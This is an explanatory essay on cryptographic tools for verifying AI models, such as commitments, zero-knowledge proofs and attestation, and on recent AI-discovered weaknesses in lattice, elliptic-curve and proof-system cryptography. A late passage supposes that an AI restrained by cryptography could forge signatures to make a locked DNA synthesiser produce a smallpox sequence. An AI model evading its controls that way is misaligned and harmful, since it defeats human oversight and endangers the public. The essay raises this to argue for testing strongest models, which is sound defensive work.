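In theory, proof systems of this kind exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. One example is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. But someone must first define a correct answer precisely enough to write the verifier.

| Task | What a verifier could check | What would remain open |
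|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of names | The names are in order and none is missing or new | Nothing |
| Prove a theorem | Lean accepts the proof | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Write a program | The program meets a formal specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Summarise a contract | Each quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
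| Recommend a treatment | The dose is within the approved range | Whether it is the right treatment for this patient |

Partial checks are still worth having. A verifier that rejects every dose above the approved maximum would prevent some deaths, even though it couldn't tell whether the patient needed the drug. But users might wrongly assume that "verified" applies to the whole recommendation.

Another option, studied in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), is to train a second model as the verifier. The paper notes that self-proving models depend on hand-written verifiers. A trained verifier could assess a summary or a treatment plan, but nobody can show mathematically that it is sound. The user would have to rely on test results again, and the verifier might accept a persuasive wrong answer, as might the AI judges proposed for contracts between agents.

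### What investigators can do with a commitment

After an accident, investigators can start by asking what the model did in that case, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe. Suppose a hospital's AI recommended ten times the right dose, and its developer has updated the model twice since then. The developer could hand over the newest version and report that it couldn't reproduce the error, unless it had published a commitment before the accident.

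If the developer opens the commitment to investigators, they can run the original model on the original prompt. They can also try 1,000 variations of the prompt to find out whether the error was a rare accident or happens with every patient who takes a second drug. And they can compare the commitment with the one in the published safety tests to see whether the evaluators tested this version.

If the weights have to stay secret, the investigators can use the challenge that South and colleagues describe and ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave this answer. A developer that can't produce one may have been running a different model, but rounding and random word choice can also make an honest developer fail, so the investigators would have to rule out such innocent explanations first. Proofs made at the time avoid this difficulty. VRMaaS proofs, for example, can still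 be checked after the provider switches to a newer reward model.

All this depends on what the developer has kept. A hash can't restore deleted weights, and the prompt alone isn't enough to repeat a run. The investigators would also need the developer's hidden instructions to the model, any documents it looked up, the software settings and the random numbers used to select each word. A law that required commitments should therefore also require companies to keep the weights and these records for several years. Even a very large model takes up only about a terabyte, so storage would cost little.

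## When AI finds weaknesses in cryptography

A commitment that a developer publishes today will help investigators in five years only if nobody has learned by then how to find two sets of weights with the same hash. Cryptographers believe that finding such a pair is infeasible but cannot prove it. A proof would also resolve the best-known open question in computer science by showing that P is different from NP. In practice, cryptographers trust that a problem is hard once many skilled people have tried for years to solve it and failed, and those attempts now involve AI.

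The signature scheme HAWK had survived scrutiny since 2022, including two rounds of expert review, according to qtonicquantum, a vendor's newsletter. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview did most of the research, while people chose the direction and checked the results, The Hacker News (2026) reports. HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack was published. HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard, so nobody had to replace it.

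### What each tool depends on

Most signatures in use today depend on elliptic curves. A computer can quickly add a point on such a curve to itself $k$ times, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover $k$ from the result. The number $k$ is the private key and the result is the public key. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could recover $k$ quickly.

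| Tool | What it rests on | What a large quantum computer would break | What a new algorithm could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain signatures | 256-bit elliptic curves | Ownership: it could work out private keys and spend the money | The same, if it solves the curve problem |
| Hash-based proofs | A hash function | Very little, and longer hashes would make up for it | Commitments and soundness, if it finds collisions |
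| Curve-based proofs | Elliptic curves, often of a special kind called pairing-friendly | Soundness: it could forge proofs | The same, if it solves the curve problem |
| Lattice schemes | Equations with small errors | Nothing known at a practical cost | The encryption and signatures meant to replace today's |
| Attestation keys | Mostly elliptic curves | Attestation: it could sign a report for a program that never ran | The same, if it solves the curve problem |

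FlashProve is a hash-based system, so it relies on a hash function rather than an elliptic curve or lattice. Its security requires that nobody can find collisions in the function and that the function's output is as good as random for choosing challenges.

Many curve-based proof systems need a setup that uses secret random numbers, which the participants must then destroy. The public parameters contain curve points computed from those numbers, so anyone who could recover the numbers from the points could forge proofs. The private data behind old proofs would often stay safe, because many of these systems hide it in a way that no amount of computing can undo.

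An attacker would need only the manufacturer's public key to start forging attestations. The researchers who broke into AMD and Intel servers needed physical access to a chip.

### The four lattice papers

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Several of the new US standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them amounts to solving equations that contain small errors. If the secret numbers are $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, then $2a + 5b$ is 26, or 9 modulo 17, and the public key might give 10 instead. Without the errors, two such equations would usually reveal the secret. With hundreds of unknowns and an error in every equation, no known method can find the secret in a practical amount of time.

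Random coefficients for all these equations would make the keys very large. The standards therefore use structured lattices, in which each row of 256 coefficients is a shifted copy of the row before, with one sign changed, so one row is enough to describe all 256. This regularity might help an attacker, so some cryptographers prefer unstructured lattices despite their larger keys.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. 每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, counts 541 pages and 132 main theorems, all checked in Lean. One paper gives a quantum attack that exploits the structure. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

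The main paper's title had leaked through a badly made cryptographic commitment. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the title to show that he knew about the work, but he had not added a random string to the title before hashing it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings until one matched the hash, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose account is quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026).

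Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of coefficients in a row, $k$ is the number of structured components, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. To see why this impressed theorists, ignore $k$ and compare $n^{\log_2 n}$ with $2^n$. When $n$ doubles from 256 to 512, the second grows from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$, but the first grows only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. Scaling up $n$ therefore buys much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had thought.

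The factors left out of that comparison protect the standards. If these factors, including $\mathrm{poly}(k)$, multiply the exponent by 16, $2^{64}$ becomes $2^{1{,}024}$. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1{,}000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the two standards it threatens, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, and the attack becomes much slower as $k$ grows. Aaronson thinks the attack's eventual importance may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce that slowdown.

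CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less work. It also recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and using software that lets engineers swap schemes quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is the greater risk.

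The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. These positions are compatible because NIST was judging particular key sizes, while Anthropic was judging how well all cryptography based on structured lattices may hold up over decades.

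### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, which protects the government's classified systems, warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

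Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company has named an algorithm or published its methods. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

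In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples include most elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography but not RSA, an older method based on factoring. Valsorda also argues that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in building quantum computers.

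The inference is plausible but far from certain. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not call any of the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even when an attack is impractical to carry out.

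If Valsorda is right, some tools for verifying AI would be damaged more than others. Intel signs its attestations with P-256, while AMD uses the larger curve P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. Bitcoin and Ethereum use another 256-bit curve, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies have not said whether Bitcoin's signatures are affected. Many curve-based proofs would also be at risk, but not FlashProve's. Even so, a customer who downloads FlashProve's commitment from a website still relies on the website's signature.

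The secrecy gives defenders time, but it leaves designers of new systems guessing which assumptions to avoid. The secrecy may also last. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has already halted the companies' research in this area.

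### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm breaks so little

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by AI and checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and many conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The refutation shows that some method needs only $2^{f(n)}$ steps, where $f(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$.

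An attacker can translate the task of breaking a hash function or a cipher into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the translation needs a variable for nearly every intermediate bit of the calculation. If that comes to 100,000 variables and the new method takes $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps for $n$ variables, the attack would take about $2^{6{,}000}$ steps, while guessing a 128-bit key takes at most $2^{128}$.

Cryptography can remain usable despite attacks that run in less than exponential time, as RSA shows. Mathematicians have known how to factor numbers that quickly since the 1980s, and RSA's users responded with longer keys. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more serious, but whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

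The refutation does have some consequences for cryptography. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These attacks build on the refutation and run on ordinary computers, and CIRG treats them as separate from Anthropic's quantum attack.

### Proof systems that accepted false statements

A proof system can also fail while its hash function and curves remain sound. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a widely studied type of proof system, versions of which were in use. They exploited the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which a hash replaces the verifier's random challenge. They put the hash function inside the program whose output the prover has to prove. The program can then calculate the challenge itself and produce an error that this particular challenge won't detect.

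The attacker has to choose or alter the program, so a verifier who insists on a known, clean version has some protection. But the altered program can give the same outputs as the original, so testing it would not reveal the change. One fix is to use a hash function too complex to be computed by the programs that the system can prove.

Another problem concerned how many entries a verifier must read from a Reed–Solomon encoding. Suppose the encoded list is four times as long as the data. Under the proven bounds, checking one random entry may miss a bad list about half the time, so the verifier must read 128 entries to reduce the risk to 1 in $2^{128}$. Some designers relied on a conjecture that each check misses only a quarter of the time, which would make 64 entries enough. Late in 2025, mathematicians disproved the strongest forms of this conjecture. This removed part of the argument for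 the security of systems in use, though it did not produce forged proofs for them. Verifiers can compensate by reading more entries, which makes the proofs longer.

Machine-checked proofs would have helped with the second problem, because a proof in Lean can use a conjecture only if someone states it as an assumption, where readers can find it. Such proofs would help less with the first problem if the theorem treated the hash as perfectly random, because the attack depends on how a real hash function differs from that ideal.

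### Better proofs and better attacks

AI can help both attackers and defenders. Much of its defensive work consists of proving that nobody can cheat a particular protocol if a certain problem is hard. FlashProve's Lean proofs are an example, and they make errors in that reasoning much less likely. They would remain valid even if somebody broke the hash function, but the protocol would then be useless.

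A serious attack that failed is still the best available evidence that the problem itself is hard. Anthropic reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful support for them. A failure is more informative if outsiders know how thorough the attempt was, so CIRG urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

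When a proposal uses cryptography to restrain an AI, the attacker may be the AI itself. An AI that found a way to forge signatures could sign the smallpox sequence, and the locked DNA synthesiser would make the DNA without violating the theorem about its program. The danger is greatest if the AI finds the weakness before anyone else does, which is a reason to test the strongest models on the schemes that are supposed to contain them.

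### Changing a ledger that resists change

HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nothing depended on it. Websites are slower to change, but browser makers and server operators can update their software, and certificate authorities can issue new keys. The US government's deadlines for changing its most important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

No operator can order a blockchain to upgrade, so most of the network has to agree on new rules, and anyone who refuses can carry on with the old version as a separate chain. Each owner then has to use their old key to move their money to a new kind of address before a thief breaks that key and takes the money. Owners who have died or lost their keys cannot do this, so the network must either freeze their money, which breaks the promise that nobody can take it, or leave it for whoever breaks the old keys first.

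The new signatures are also larger, which matters because thousands of computers have to store every one. A typical blockchain signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Signatures that depend only on hash functions avoid the doubts about lattices, but the smallest in NIST's standard takes 7,856 bytes.

Smart contracts can be even harder to repair. If a permanent contract contains a verifier for curve-based proofs, it will keep releasing money for forged proofs after the curve is broken. Developers can avoid this by making the contract replaceable, but then whoever holds the upgrade key can also change the rules. The same tradeoff applies to Carlson's ledger of AI ethics, which nobody is supposed to be able to alter. An emergency procedure for replacing signatures would give people, or an AI, a way to alter it.

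Hardware has a similar problem when its keys or signing method are built into the chip. The NSA warns that equipment bought now without post-quantum protection could need costly replacement later.

Old records are easier to protect if someone acts in time. A developer can hash its archived weights again with a stronger function and publish the new hash while the old function is still secure. A safety report signed in 2026 can remain credible after its signature scheme fails if the report's hash was in a public log before the failure. An attacker could forge the signature but could not insert the forged report into the earlier log without also breaking the hash function.
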